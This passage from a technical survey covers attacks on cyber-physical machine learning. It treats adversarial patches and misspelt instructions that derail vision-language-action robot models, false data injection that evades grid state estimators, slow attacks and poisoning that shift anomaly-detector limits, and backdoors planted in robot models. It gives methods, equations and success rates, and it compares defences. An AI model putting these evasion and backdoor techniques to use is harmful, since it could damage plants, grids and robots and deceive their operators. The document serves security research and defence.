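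In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) attribute much of the weakness to attention, which the model uses to weigh different parts of the image. Each part gets a score *s*, and its weight is *eˢ* divided by the sum of *eˢ* over all parts. Suppose an image has 256 parts, the part showing the gripper scores 4, and every other part scores 0. The gripper then gets 18 percent of the weight. If a patch covers one of the other parts and scores 8, it gets 91 percent, and the gripper's share falls below 2 percent even though the gripper is still in full view. In their tests, patches designed only to attract attention caused far more failures than patches designed only to disturb the meaning of the image.

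*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) found that some patches produce internal features resembling those of the robot, as if a second arm were in the scene. The two explanations are compatible, since a model has good reason to attend to its own arm. In simulation, adding a picture of a second, ordinary-looking arm cut OpenVLA's average success rate from 68 to 4 percent and π0's from 92 to 45 percent. Factories often have several arms side by side, so this could be a reliability problem even without an attacker.

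Small errors can also grow during a task. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, bound how far apart two runs can end up after *K* steps:

*δ_K ≤ L · Σₖ α^(K−1−k) · εₖ*, with *k* running from 0 to *K* − 1.

Here *εₖ* is the difference between the commands at step *k*, *L* limits how strongly a command affects the robot's state, and *α* limits how much an existing difference grows per step. If *α* is 1.1 and the task has 20 steps, an error in the first step counts 6.1 times as much as the same error in the last. If *α* is 0.8, as in a lane-keeping loop that removes a fifth of the deviation per step, early errors almost vanish. Handling objects is often closer to the case where errors grow, because a robot that has knocked over a cup can't undo the mistake just by steering back.

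An attacker can also change the text instruction given to the robot. The model reads the instruction again at every step, so a single change affects the whole task. Text in the camera image, such as a label on a box, might mislead a robot in the same way. Yin and Zhang point to earlier work in which instructions hidden in images misled vision-language models, which developers use to build many VLA models. For robots, however, the evidence is much stronger for attacks through typed instructions. In their review of earlier work in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report that researchers have also used language to get robots to perform harmful tasks.

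### Printed patches and a textured ball

Wang, Han and colleagues tested whether an attacker who has seen only the start of a task can disrupt the rest. The attacker uses information from inside the model to compute one fixed patch from the first 10 to 40 camera frames. In simulated tests on LIBERO, a standard collection of robot-arm tasks, the model OpenVLA failed 81 percent of the time when the patch was based on 30 frames and 59 percent when it was based on 10.

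They then printed an 18-centimetre patch and placed it in front of a real arm running OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 percent when putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58 to 8 percent when moving a toy tiger between bowls. Each figure comes from 50 trials. They did not test an ordinary picture of the same size on the real arm, and any unfamiliar object can confuse these models. In Yin and Zhang's simulations, a random patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23 to 50 percent. Such confusion could explain part of the drop on the real arm, but probably not most of it.

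The "partially observable" in the title refers to what the attacker sees, while the patch stays in view for the rest of the task. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an object that the robot sees less consistently, a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres in the workspace of a two-armed robot with three cameras. π0's success rate in uncluttered simulated scenes fell by 40 percentage points when all three cameras could see the ball and by 19 points when only one could. A larger ball worked less well because it often moved partly out of the cameras' view.

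In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) held a printed patch in the camera's view while a real robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped, resumed when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. They did not report the number of trials, but the demonstration suggests that a robot can recover once the patch is gone, at least if nothing has fallen or broken in the meantime.

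### Simulated and real robots

Real robots fail more often than simulated ones in some of these experiments even without an attack, so the drop in percentage points can be misleading. A fairer measure is the share of normal successes that the attack removes:

| Study and model | Simulation: success without → with attack | Real robot: success without → with attack | Share of successes lost, simulated / real |
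|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, π0 | 76% → 37% | 60% → 28% | 51% / 53% |
| Yang and colleagues, RDT (another two-armed model) | 58% → 27% | 43% → 18% | 54% / 59% |
| Yin and Zhang, OpenVLA in simulation | 77% → 0% | 72% → 23% | 100% / 68% |
| Wang, Xu and Li, OpenVLA | 68% → 5% | 95% → 25% | 93% / 74% |

Yang and colleagues offer the best comparison, because their figures in the table cover the same five tasks in simulation and on the real robot. They report that about 82 percent of the attack's effect carried over to the real robot. That is correct in percentage points, but relative to normal performance, the ball did at least as much damage on the real robot as in simulation. They did not test a plain ball, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the pattern. In the other two studies, the real tasks differed from the simulated ones, and the attack was somewhat less effective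 on them but still reduced successes by more than two thirds.

Better performance under normal conditions does not seem to protect a model against attacks. In Yin and Zhang's simulations, an improved version of OpenVLA failed 3 percent of the time without an attack and 98 percent of the time with one.

### What the attacker needs to know

Han and colleagues compared white-box and black-box attacks on the same simulated tasks. The black-box attacker saw only the commands that the model returned.

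| Condition | OpenVLA fails | π0-FAST (a variant of π0) fails |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 24% | 15% |
| Ordinary patch | 40% | 21% |
| Black-box attack, older method | 42% | 31% |
| Black-box attack, new method | 86% | 100% |
| White-box attack, new method | 100% | 100% |

The new method removes most of the protection that keeping a model secret gave against the older black-box attack on OpenVLA, which barely did better than an ordinary patch. But it needs many queries, about 205,000 per patch in the standard setting. A company that doesn't let outsiders query its model, or limits the number of queries, makes this attack much harder.

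An attacker may not need to query the target if its developers started from a public model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that patches computed on OpenVLA cut the average success of a fine-tuned relative from 98 to 6 percent in simulation. Wang, Xu and Li later used the same method against π0, whose success fell only from 92 to 76 percent. A different attack reduced it to 21 percent, so π0 does not resist all patches.

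### Redirecting a whole task

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do a task the attacker has chosen. Puthumanaillam and colleagues attempted the harder attack by changing a few characters in the typed instruction. For example, a robot told to put a bowl on the stove, with "stove" slightly misspelt, put the bowl on a plate instead. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot failed the original task and completed the attacker's, and the altered instruction still read like the original without mentioning the new goal.

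In simulation, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on seven of nine models, changing an average of 3.4 characters. Success rates ranged from 83 percent to 97.5 percent, with the highest for π0.5, a successor to π0. These rates cover only scenes in which the model could do both tasks when given unaltered instructions. On a real robot arm, the success rate on the original task also fell sharply.

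To find such a misspelling, the attacker runs candidate instructions in the same scene and keeps those that produce movements close to the desired ones. The attacker has to test each candidate in a complete run, because a changed first movement leads to different camera images later. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also examined the internal representations of π0.5 and found that the misspelt destination word caused most of the effect. When they replaced that word's representation with that of the correct word, the first movements no longer headed for the attacker's goal.

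An attacker who can edit the instruction could simply write "put the bowl on the plate", but a misspelling looks like a harmless typo to an operator who checks the command. The attacker finds these misspellings by searching, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of accidental typos.

### Defences and their cost

Simple image filters hardly help. In simulations by Wang, Han and colleagues, compressing the images lowered the failure rate from 81 to 79 percent, and blurring them lowered it to 80 percent.

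Cleaning up the instruction works better against text attacks. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested several methods on π0.5:

| Treatment of the instruction | Normal success retained | Attacks that still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| Tidying spaces | 99% | 84% |
| Removing punctuation | 99% | 58% |
| Correcting spelling | 97% | 32% |
| Replacing it with the nearest approved task | 94% | 7% |

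The last method is more limiting than the table shows, because the robot can then do only the tasks on the list, and accepting free-form instructions is a main attraction of VLA models. That limit may be worth accepting for a factory robot with ten jobs. The method does not stop an attacker from substituting another approved task.

Fine-tuning on attacked images, a form of adversarial training, can reduce normal performance in robots too. In one result from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the training raised the failure rate without an attack from 12 to 17 percent. Yin and Zhang found that even with this defence, their own patches still caused 97 percent of simulated tasks to fail.

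Their alternative trains a copy of the model on patched images and penalises the copy when its attention differs from the original model's attention on clean images. In simulation, this reduced failures under attack from 100 to 26 percent, even when they recomputed the patches against the defended model. Failures without an attack stayed at 23 percent. In 2,000 trials on a real arm, the original model succeeded 72 percent of the time without a patch and 23 percent with one, while the defended model succeeded 67 percent of the time with one. They did not test the defended model on the real arm without a patch, so it is unknown whether the defence lowers the success rate there. The method adds no computation while the robot is working.

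Wang, Xu and Li instead compare what the model sees with what the robot's joint sensors measure. The joint positions and the camera's calibration determine where the arm should appear in the image. The software then estimates where the model perceives the arm, as a set of weights *pₖ* over the parts of the image, and computes

*D = √(Σₖ pₖdₖ²)*,

where *dₖ* is the distance from part *k* to the expected position of the arm. If 5 percent of the weight falls on a spot 10 units away and the rest falls on the arm, *D* is 2.2. If a patch at that spot attracts 60 percent, *D* rises to 7.7. Above a threshold, the software raises an alarm and makes the model ignore the most suspicious parts of the image.

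In simulation, the defence left normal success rates almost unchanged, at 68 percent for OpenVLA and 92 percent for π0. A real arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both a patch and the defence. With only 20 trials, the defended arm's true success rate could be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. The researchers also designed patches to evade the check, but those that escaped detection did little more harm than random noise.

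The check relies on trustworthy joint sensors, and it can miss a patch that affects how the model sees the target object but not the arm. The patches by Wang, Han and colleagues would be a useful test of the check because they are designed to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction. *CertVLA* (2026) applies the idea behind patch certificates to robot commands. According to Wang, Xu and Li, this requires running the model several times for each decision, which takes much more computation and may be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

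## False measurements in power grids and industrial plants

A robot can check its camera images against its joint sensors only if the joint sensors are accurate. Controllers and operators in power grids and industrial plants rely almost entirely on readings from sensors such as meters, flow sensors and thermometers. An attacker who has broken into a meter or the network behind it can replace a reading with any number. Grid operators have compared their meters with one another since long before machine learning, mainly because meters fail.

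### State estimation and the residual test

A grid's control room needs to know the voltage angle at every bus, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Differences between these angles largely determine how much power flows along each line. State estimation means computing the condition of a physical process from noisy measurements. In the simplified linear model of a grid,

*z = Hx + e*,

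where *x* stands for the unknown voltage angles, *z* for the measurements and *e* for the noise. The matrix *H* describes the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. A grid has more meters than unknowns, so no *x* fits all the readings perfectly. The estimator chooses the best compromise,

*x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz*,

where *W* gives accurate meters more weight. The part of the readings that the estimate can't explain, *z − Hx̂*, is the residual. If its length exceeds a threshold *τ*, the software raises an alarm.

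In the smallest possible example, two sensors measure the same quantity and read 10.1 and 9.9. The matrix *H* is then a column of two ones, and the estimate is the average of the readings. Suppose the threshold is 0.5:

| Change by the attacker | Readings | Estimate | Length of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 and 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.14 | No |
| Adds 3 to the first sensor | 13.1 and 9.9 | 11.5 | 2.26 | Yes |
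| Adds 3 to both sensors | 13.1 and 12.9 | 13.0 | 0.14 | No |

### False data injection

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the trick in the last row works for any number of meters. The attacker picks an error *c* for the estimated state and adds *a = Hc* to the readings. Because the estimator is linear, the new estimate is

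*x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c*,

and the new residual is

*(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂*.

This is the same residual as before the attack, so readings that passed the test still pass it, however large *c* is. The test checks only whether the readings are consistent with one another, and after the attack they are consistent with a state the grid could really be in.

The attacker has to know *H* and control every meter that *a* changes, which may be only a few. Liu and colleagues simulated standard test grids, the largest with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, and in each of them four meters were enough to falsify part of the state. Four can be enough because the angle of a bus at the end of a single line affects only four measurements: the power at that bus, the power at its neighbour and the flow at each end of the line. Falsifying a particular angle of the attacker's choice took at most 27 meters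 in the largest grid, and falsifying ten angles at once took between 55 and 140.

Knowing *H* is the harder part, since power companies keep it secret. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, found that attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to catch because they made large, inconsistent changes.

Keeping a grid's model secret may not protect it for long. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the residual as the distance between the readings and the set of all readings that the laws of physics allow. An attack that moves the readings within this set does not show up in the residual, even with the nonlinear equations of real alternating-current grids. In simulations of grids with 14 to 200 buses, they learned the shape of the set from past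 measurements and the general form of the equations, without a model of the particular grid.

Hoque and colleagues confirmed the blind spot with a full nonlinear estimator on a simulated 14-bus grid. Their attack shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees. The test statistic averaged 43.6 with and without the attack, and the test never raised an alarm.

### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

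When two sensors disagree, an operator knows that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. With three sensors, two honest ones can outvote a corrupted one. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out the general limit for systems that change over time. In their model,

*x(t+1) = Ax(t)* and *y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)*,

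where *e(t)* can take any value for a corrupted sensor and is zero for all others. The state can be recovered despite any *q* corrupted sensors if and only if, for every pair of different starting states, more than 2*q* sensors would give different readings at some point during the observation. If only 2*q* sensors could tell two states apart, an attacker could make half of them report the wrong one. The vote would then be *q* against *q*. With *p* sensors in total, *q* therefore has to be less than *p*/2. A system with five sensors can tolerate at most two corrupted ones, and a system with two sensors can tolerate none.

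The result assumes an exactly known linear model, no measurement noise and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. It also requires redundancy. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems reach the maximum, but "almost all" here refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, and the matrices of real networks contain many zeros.

Only four meters react to the angle of a bus at the end of a line, so a single snapshot guarantees recovery from at most one corrupted meter, even in a grid with 1,122 meters. If an attacker corrupts two of the four, the alarm may sound, but the readings alone can't show which pair is corrupted. Observing the grid for longer helps only if a change at that bus eventually affects other meters.

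Engineers can't easily calculate the limit for a large plant either. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent condition that the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2*q* sensors are removed. Checking this means searching through combinations of sensors, and for 50 sensors and *q* = 5, there are about 10 billion sets of ten to remove.

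### What learned detectors add

The residual test needs equations, and many plants lack a complete set. A learned anomaly detector needs only records of normal operation. It may learn, for example, that a certain pump starts shortly after a certain valve opens, or that two tanks never fill at the same time. It can also catch attacks that pass the residual test, because a state can be physically possible but very unusual.

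Much of the research uses data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for experiments. According to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), the plant treats five gallons of water a minute in six stages. *SRLR* (2025) describes the main dataset, which covers 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks.

Learned detectors vary widely in quality. *SRLR* compared four of them on a system that keeps a grid's frequency steady. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.27 to 0.99. The worst detector flagged every attacked data point, but about five in six of its alarms were false.

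Test methods can also make a detector look better than it is. Hoque and colleagues trained one on network traffic and electrical measurements, cut into half-second windows. It scored 0.96 when they shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test data. Neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so shuffling puts near-copies of the test data into the training data. When the detector was trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones, its average score was 0.88, and on the last quarter of the recordings it was 0.80. Even these figures may be too high, because each type of attack came from a separate recording session, and the detector may have learned to recognise the session instead of the attack.

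A detector also can't find an attack that doesn't show up in its data. In a test on real grid-control traffic, Hoque and colleagues gave a detector only information about the messages, such as their type and timing, and not the message bodies, which contain the reported values. The detector found 98 percent of the windows in which an attacker blocked reports, but only 11 percent of those in which an attacker changed a reported value.

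### Detection before and after evasion

A detector learns a boundary between normal and abnormal readings, and that boundary will be wrong in places. An attacker can look for false readings that serve their purpose but still fall on the normal side. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a tank of sulphuric acid. If an attacker alters the reported flow without triggering the detector, the tank may overflow unnoticed.

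Such an attacker has less freedom than one who edits an image, because the readings have to remain physically consistent. Hoque and colleagues imposed this constraint in a simulated 14-bus grid by requiring each set of false readings to match a valid state of the linear model, which also let the readings pass the residual test. Their learned detector initially scored 0.97 on these attacks. When the attacker searched for states that the detector would accept, the score fell to 0.33, about what a detector that never raised an alarm would get on equal numbers of normal and attacked states.

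In a harder version, some lines had no meters. The detector scored 0.89 without evasion, but under evasion it found only 26 percent of the attacks. Retraining it on physically possible attacks, a form of adversarial training, raised that share to 53 percent but lowered the score without evasion to 0.84. The grid was small and simulated, and the attacker could see how confident the detector was about each attempt. An attacker without that feedback would probably do worse.

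Some detectors compress the readings, reconstruct them and raise an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. Xiao and Weng point out that these detectors share the residual test's blind spot because they also measure the distance from a set of consistent readings. Attackers can also contaminate the data used to retrain a detector. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested eleven detectors on SWaT data and found that good scores on clean data did not imply robustness to contaminated training data.

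### Attacks that build up slowly

A detector can also track how the state estimate changes over time. Hoque and colleagues tested one that predicts the next estimate from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. A sudden false shift causes a large error immediately. But if the attacker introduces the shift slowly enough, it becomes part of the trend and the errors stay small.

Their alternative learns how the parts of a grid normally move together. In the 14-bus grid, the 27 state variables mostly followed six joint patterns, driven by changes in demand. The test measures how far an estimate lies outside these patterns, which depends on the size of the false shift and not on how quickly it arrived. They ran 50 attacks at each speed, with thresholds meant to cause a false alarm in about 5 percent of runs without an attack:

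| Shift per step | 14 buses: trend test | 14 buses: pattern test | 118 buses: trend test | 118 buses: pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The pattern test is clearly better against slow attacks, but a patient attacker still has a fair chance of evading it in the larger grid. An attacker can also aim for a smaller error, since the pattern test found a lasting shift of 0.1 degrees in the 14-bus grid only half the time. An attacker who shifted many buses together along the normal patterns could evade the test altogether, but would have much less choice about which error to cause.

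### Why most alarms are false

A detector that runs once a second performs 86,400 tests a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it raises about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes.

If the plant suffers one ten-minute attack a year and the detector flags 90 percent of the attacked seconds, it raises 540 correct alarms and about 31,500 false ones, so an alarm has a 1.7 percent chance of being real. The same detector would look excellent on the SWaT test data, where about 12 percent of the data points belong to attacks and over 99 percent of its alarms would be correct. Its detection and false alarm rates are the same in both cases, but attacks are thousands of times rarer in the plant.

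Published false-alarm rates are often far above 0.1 percent. The traffic detector tested by Hoque and colleagues had a rate of 2.4 percent on two-minute windows, or about six false alarms per eight-hour shift. One of their defences against evasion, randomised smoothing, raised the rate to 9.1 percent on half-second windows, which would mean nearly 16,000 false alarms a day in continuous operation.

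A detector that runs every second needs a false alarm rate of about 0.00004 percent to average one false alarm a month. Engineers can wait for several alarms in a row before responding, which helps if false alarms occur independently. They often don't, because a worn valve or an unusual batch can disturb the readings for hours.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker alter measurements more without being detected. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this tradeoff for residual detectors in general. In the two-sensor example, with a threshold of 0.5, an attacker who controls only the first sensor can add 0.5 to its reading without causing an alarm. If the operator doubles the threshold to 1, the attacker can add 1.2.

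### Load forecasting and learned control

False data can also mislead models that aren't designed to detect attacks. Grid operators use forecasts of electricity demand to decide which power stations to run. If a model predicts 200 megawatts more demand for every degree the temperature drops, falsifying the temperature by 3 degrees shifts the forecast by 600 megawatts. The operator then has to make up the difference from reserves or at short notice. If the weather data come from outside the grid's network, the attacker may not need access to that network. The error becomes obvious once the real demand arrives, but by then the operator has already scheduled the power stations.

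A learned controller leaves less time to correct a false reading, because it turns the reading into a command within one control period. If a controller uses a simple formula, engineers can calculate the largest command that a given measurement error could cause. This calculation is much harder for a neural network, because it may react strongly to one small change in its input and hardly at all to another.

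### Protected meters and physical laws

An attack of the form *a = Hc* has to change the reading of every meter that would react to the false state. If the attacker can't alter the second of the two sensors, adding 3 to the first one causes an alarm. In a larger grid, the operator can rule out these attacks by protecting a set of meters that is enough to determine the whole state. This takes at least as many meters as there are unknowns, or roughly 300 of the 1,122 in the largest grid that Liu and colleagues simulated. The operator also has to protect the network between the meters and the control room.

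Physical laws help to expose attackers who know the system only approximately. In a grid, the differences in voltage angle around any closed loop of lines must add up to zero. If the measured flows around a loop of three lines imply differences of 2, 3 and −4.6 degrees, the sum is off by 0.4 degrees, and at least one reading is wrong if that gap is larger than noise can explain. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) added loop constraints to a detector and tested it on simulated grids with 14 to 118 buses. The constraints separated attacked readings from normal ones better than purely data-driven detection did. The attacks in these tests came from models trained on past data, which reproduce the physics imperfectly. An exact attack *a = Hc* also satisfies the loop constraints, because it changes the flows just as a real change in the angles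 would.

Water plants can use the conservation of mass in the same way. If 5 litres a second flow into a tank with a base of 2 square metres and 3 litres flow out, the level has to rise by 1 millimetre a second. A level sensor that reports no change contradicts the flow meters. An attacker who controls all three sensors can make their readings consistent.

### Secret test signals

Consistency checks are also weak against replay, in which an attacker records normal readings and plays them back while the real process deviates from them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, hid its effects from the operators this way. One defence against replay is watermarking, in which the controller adds a signal of its own to the commands. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*,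 class this as active detection because the controller doesn't only watch the measurements.

In a simple version, the controller adds a small random number *w(t)* to each command and keeps it secret. The real process responds, so the difference between the next reading and the reading predicted without the watermark is

*r(t+1) = b·w(t) + v(t+1)*,

where *b* is the strength of the response and *v* is noise. The detector multiplies each *w(t)* by the following *r(t+1)* and averages the products over *N* steps. If the readings are genuine, the average is close to *bσ_w²*, where *σ_w* is the standard deviation of the watermark. Replayed readings contain no response to the current watermark, so their average is close to zero. With noise of standard deviation *σ_v*, the two cases differ by about

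*(bσ_w/σ_v) · √N*

standard errors. If the watermark moves the readings by only a tenth of the noise, a difference of five standard errors takes 2,500 steps, or about 42 minutes at one step per second. A watermark twice as strong needs only about ten minutes, but it disturbs the process more and may wear out valves and pumps sooner.

This check alone does not detect an attacker who adds a constant to the genuine readings, because the response to the watermark is still in them. It also fails if the attacker can read the commands and knows the process well enough to calculate the response. Anand and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the whole system and can alter both commands and measurements can escape detection entirely. Such an attacker subtracts the effects of the false commands from the measurements, so the control room receives the measurements it expects. A separate sensor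 on a line that the attacker can't reach would still show what the process is really doing.

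## Tampering with training data and models before deployment

False measurements can do harm when a controller or operator acts on them, and again, through data poisoning, when engineers train a model on the stored data. An attacker can also tamper with the model itself before deployment.

Cyber-physical systems give attackers several ways to tamper with training data and models. The data often come from meters, cameras and vehicles that strangers can reach. Engineers retrain models on live data to keep up with drift, so someone who controls a sensor may influence later models. Most companies also rely on outside suppliers. A robot maker may start from a public model, buy demonstrations from a contractor and rent the computers for training. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use.

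### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The defender's training algorithm works correctly during a poisoning attack, but it works on the wrong data. The attacker therefore has to predict what the defender will learn from each possible change. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, write this as two nested problems. With the attacker's aim stated as harm to maximise, they are:

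maximise over *δ*: *L(θ\*)*, subject to *‖δ‖ ≤ C* and *θ\* = argmin_θ l(v + δ; θ)*.

Here *v* stands for the original data, *δ* for the attacker's change and *C* for the largest change allowed. The defender picks the parameters *θ\** that minimise the training loss *l*, and *L* measures the resulting harm. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* calls the defender's training the inner problem and the attacker's choice of data the outer problem. Solving the outer problem exactly for a large neural network would require retraining it for every candidate change, so attackers approximate the solution.

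In the simplest case, the model is a single number, the typical temperature in a room. The training data are 100 readings of 20 degrees, and the attacker adds 3 readings of 80. If training minimises the squared error, the model is the mean, which rises to (100 × 20 + 3 × 80)/103 = 21.7 degrees. If training minimises the absolute error, the model is the median, which stays at 20. Replacing the three false readings with a single one of 1,030 degrees would raise the mean to 30, but to control the median the attacker would need about as many false readings as there are genuine ones.

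The choice of loss also matters in load forecasting. If an attacker raises a randomly chosen tenth of a grid's past demand figures by 50 percent, average demand looks 5 percent higher, and an ordinary regression will tend to overestimate future demand. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates such attacks to test a regression that is less sensitive to outliers.

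### Moving an alarm limit through retraining

Anomaly detectors in industrial plants are a natural target because operators often retrain them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker can feed the detector signals that resemble a later attack during training, so that it accepts the real attack as normal.

Take again the bearing detector with a mean of 60 °C, a standard deviation of 2 °C and an alarm at 66 °C, three standard deviations above the mean. An attacker who controls 5 percent of the training readings sets them all just below 66, which causes no alarm. After retraining, the limit is 67.3 °C. The attacker moves the false readings up to the new limit and waits for the next retraining. If each round uses fresh data with the same share of false readings, the limit approaches

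*60 + 6/√(1 − 10p)*,

where *p* is that share. With 5 percent, it levels off at 68.5 °C. With 10 percent or more, it keeps rising without bound.

A detector that sets its limit using the median reading, and the median distance of readings from it, is much harder to manipulate. With 5 percent false readings, the limit rises only to about 66.5 °C, however high the false readings are. The limit would still drift if the attacker controlled a large share of the data.

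### Poisoned forecasts

An autoregressive model forecasts the next value of a series from the previous ones. Each value therefore appears in several training examples, once as the value to predict and otherwise as an input. Alfeld and colleagues point out that if the model uses the last two values, altering one value corrupts three training examples.

The simplest such model is *x(t) = θx(t−1)*. For the series 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, least-squares training gives *θ* = 0.5. If the attacker changes only the 8 to 12, *θ* becomes 0.595. The forecast is then 19 percent too high one step ahead and 69 percent too high three steps ahead, because the model multiplies by *θ* at each step.

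Alfeld and colleagues computed attacks on 100 artificial series, using models that predicted each value from the previous seven. They assumed an attacker who knew all the data and the training method. For the easiest targets, an eightfold increase in the allowed change reduced the attacker's remaining loss by only about a quarter.

Modern forecasters use longer histories, so a short alteration enters more training examples. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Target Betrays the Trigger* that an altered stretch of *k* steps enters *L + H + k − 1* training examples, where *L* is the length of the history and *H* is the length of the forecast. If both are 12 steps long, a stretch of five altered values enters 28 examples.

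### Backdoors from traffic signs to robots

Poisoning that makes a model worse across the board usually shows up in its test scores. A backdoor does not, because the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker wants a model *f* that does well on two objectives at once:

minimise *E[l(f(x), y)] + λE[l(f(x with trigger), y†)]*.

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs. The second trains it to produce the attacker's output *y†* on inputs with the trigger, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. A test set without the trigger measures only the first term.

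Vassilev and colleagues credit BadNets, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), as the first backdoor poisoning attack. One of its demonstrations was a classifier for US traffic signs that mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. The backdoor partly survived retraining for Swedish signs.

Researchers have since put backdoors into VLA models. *BadVLA* (2025) describes an attacker who runs the training, such as a company that trains models for others. The attacker first trains the part that processes images, so that a trigger pushes its internal features far from their normal values. The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. The rest never learns to handle the shifted features, so the robot strays from its task when the trigger appears. In simulation with OpenVLA, the attack success rate averaged 96 to 98 percent for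 three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a stick. Without a trigger, the robot still completed 93 to 100 percent of its tasks. Two simpler poisoning methods left the model unable to do any task.

A robot that performs a task chosen by the attacker is more useful to the attacker than one that simply fails. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, trained models on data in which 4 percent of the demonstrations showed the attacker's task. The trigger for this task was an object in the scene combined with a code word in the instruction. Averaged over three models, simulated robots carried out the attacker's task 58 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 10 to 100 percent across models and groups of tasks, and was 50 percent on a real robot arm.

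Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, needed only 1 percent and no code word. In their tests, the trigger was an object that the robot should pick up and put on a plate, whatever its instruction:

| Model | Normal success, untampered | Normal success, with backdoor | Attacker's task completed when trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 77% | 72% | 75% |
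| OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | 97% | 93% | 79% |
| π0, simulated | 94% | 91% | 78% |
| π0.5, simulated | 97% | 93% | 80% |
| π0.5, real arm | 62.5% | 60% | 57.5% |

The simulation figures for untampered models come from other publications, so small differences in the first two columns mean little. On the real arm, the training data held 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones per task. With the trigger, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its original task in 72. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for the untampered model, so a buyer who ran the same acceptance test could not tell the two models apart.

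The attack is harder than the 1 percent figure suggests. When Huang and colleagues retested the method from *AttackVLA* at 1 percent, its success rate averaged only 15.5 percent. For their own method, they also used the model's internals to adjust the object's surface, size and position, and they ran the fine-tuning themselves, with separate updates for clean and poisoned data. The full method therefore requires an attacker who controls training, such as a contractor who delivers a finished model, rather than someone who can only add a few demonstrations to a dataset. But in one group of tasks, the adjusted object still achieved 69 percent success with a single, shared set of updates, compared with 86 percent for the full method. Someone who supplies data and has a copy of the public base model might therefore succeed fairly often.

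*SilentDrift* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to be hard to notice. An attacker plants it with one poisoned demonstration per task, and it adds a small, smooth drift to a robot arm's path so that the arm misses its target without jerking.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti to trigger a backdoor in a model that answers questions about camera images. The model does not steer a car, so the work is only indirect evidence about vehicles. The paper also defines a useful measure, the share of clean inputs that set off the backdoor by accident. Because graffiti is common, accidental activations could expose the backdoor or cause harm when no attacker is near.

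*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that, in power distribution, causing a chosen forecast error does not necessarily cause much operating loss. The same error may cost little at night, when there is plenty of spare capacity, but a lot at the evening peak. The paper's simulated attacker therefore first works out which hours and variables matter most to the network's operation, then builds the backdoor around them. To activate the backdoor, the attacker must also place the trigger in the model's recent inputs, which requires continued access to some of the measurements.

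### Removing and detecting backdoors

Further training on clean data is a poor remedy for backdoors. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model for another 5,000 steps, and the attacker's success rate fell only from 86 to 73 percent, while the model's success rate in normal operation fell from 95 to 90 percent. In *BadVLA*, the backdoor still worked 91 to 98 percent of the time, on average, after fine-tuning for other groups of tasks. Compressing the camera images made little difference in either study.

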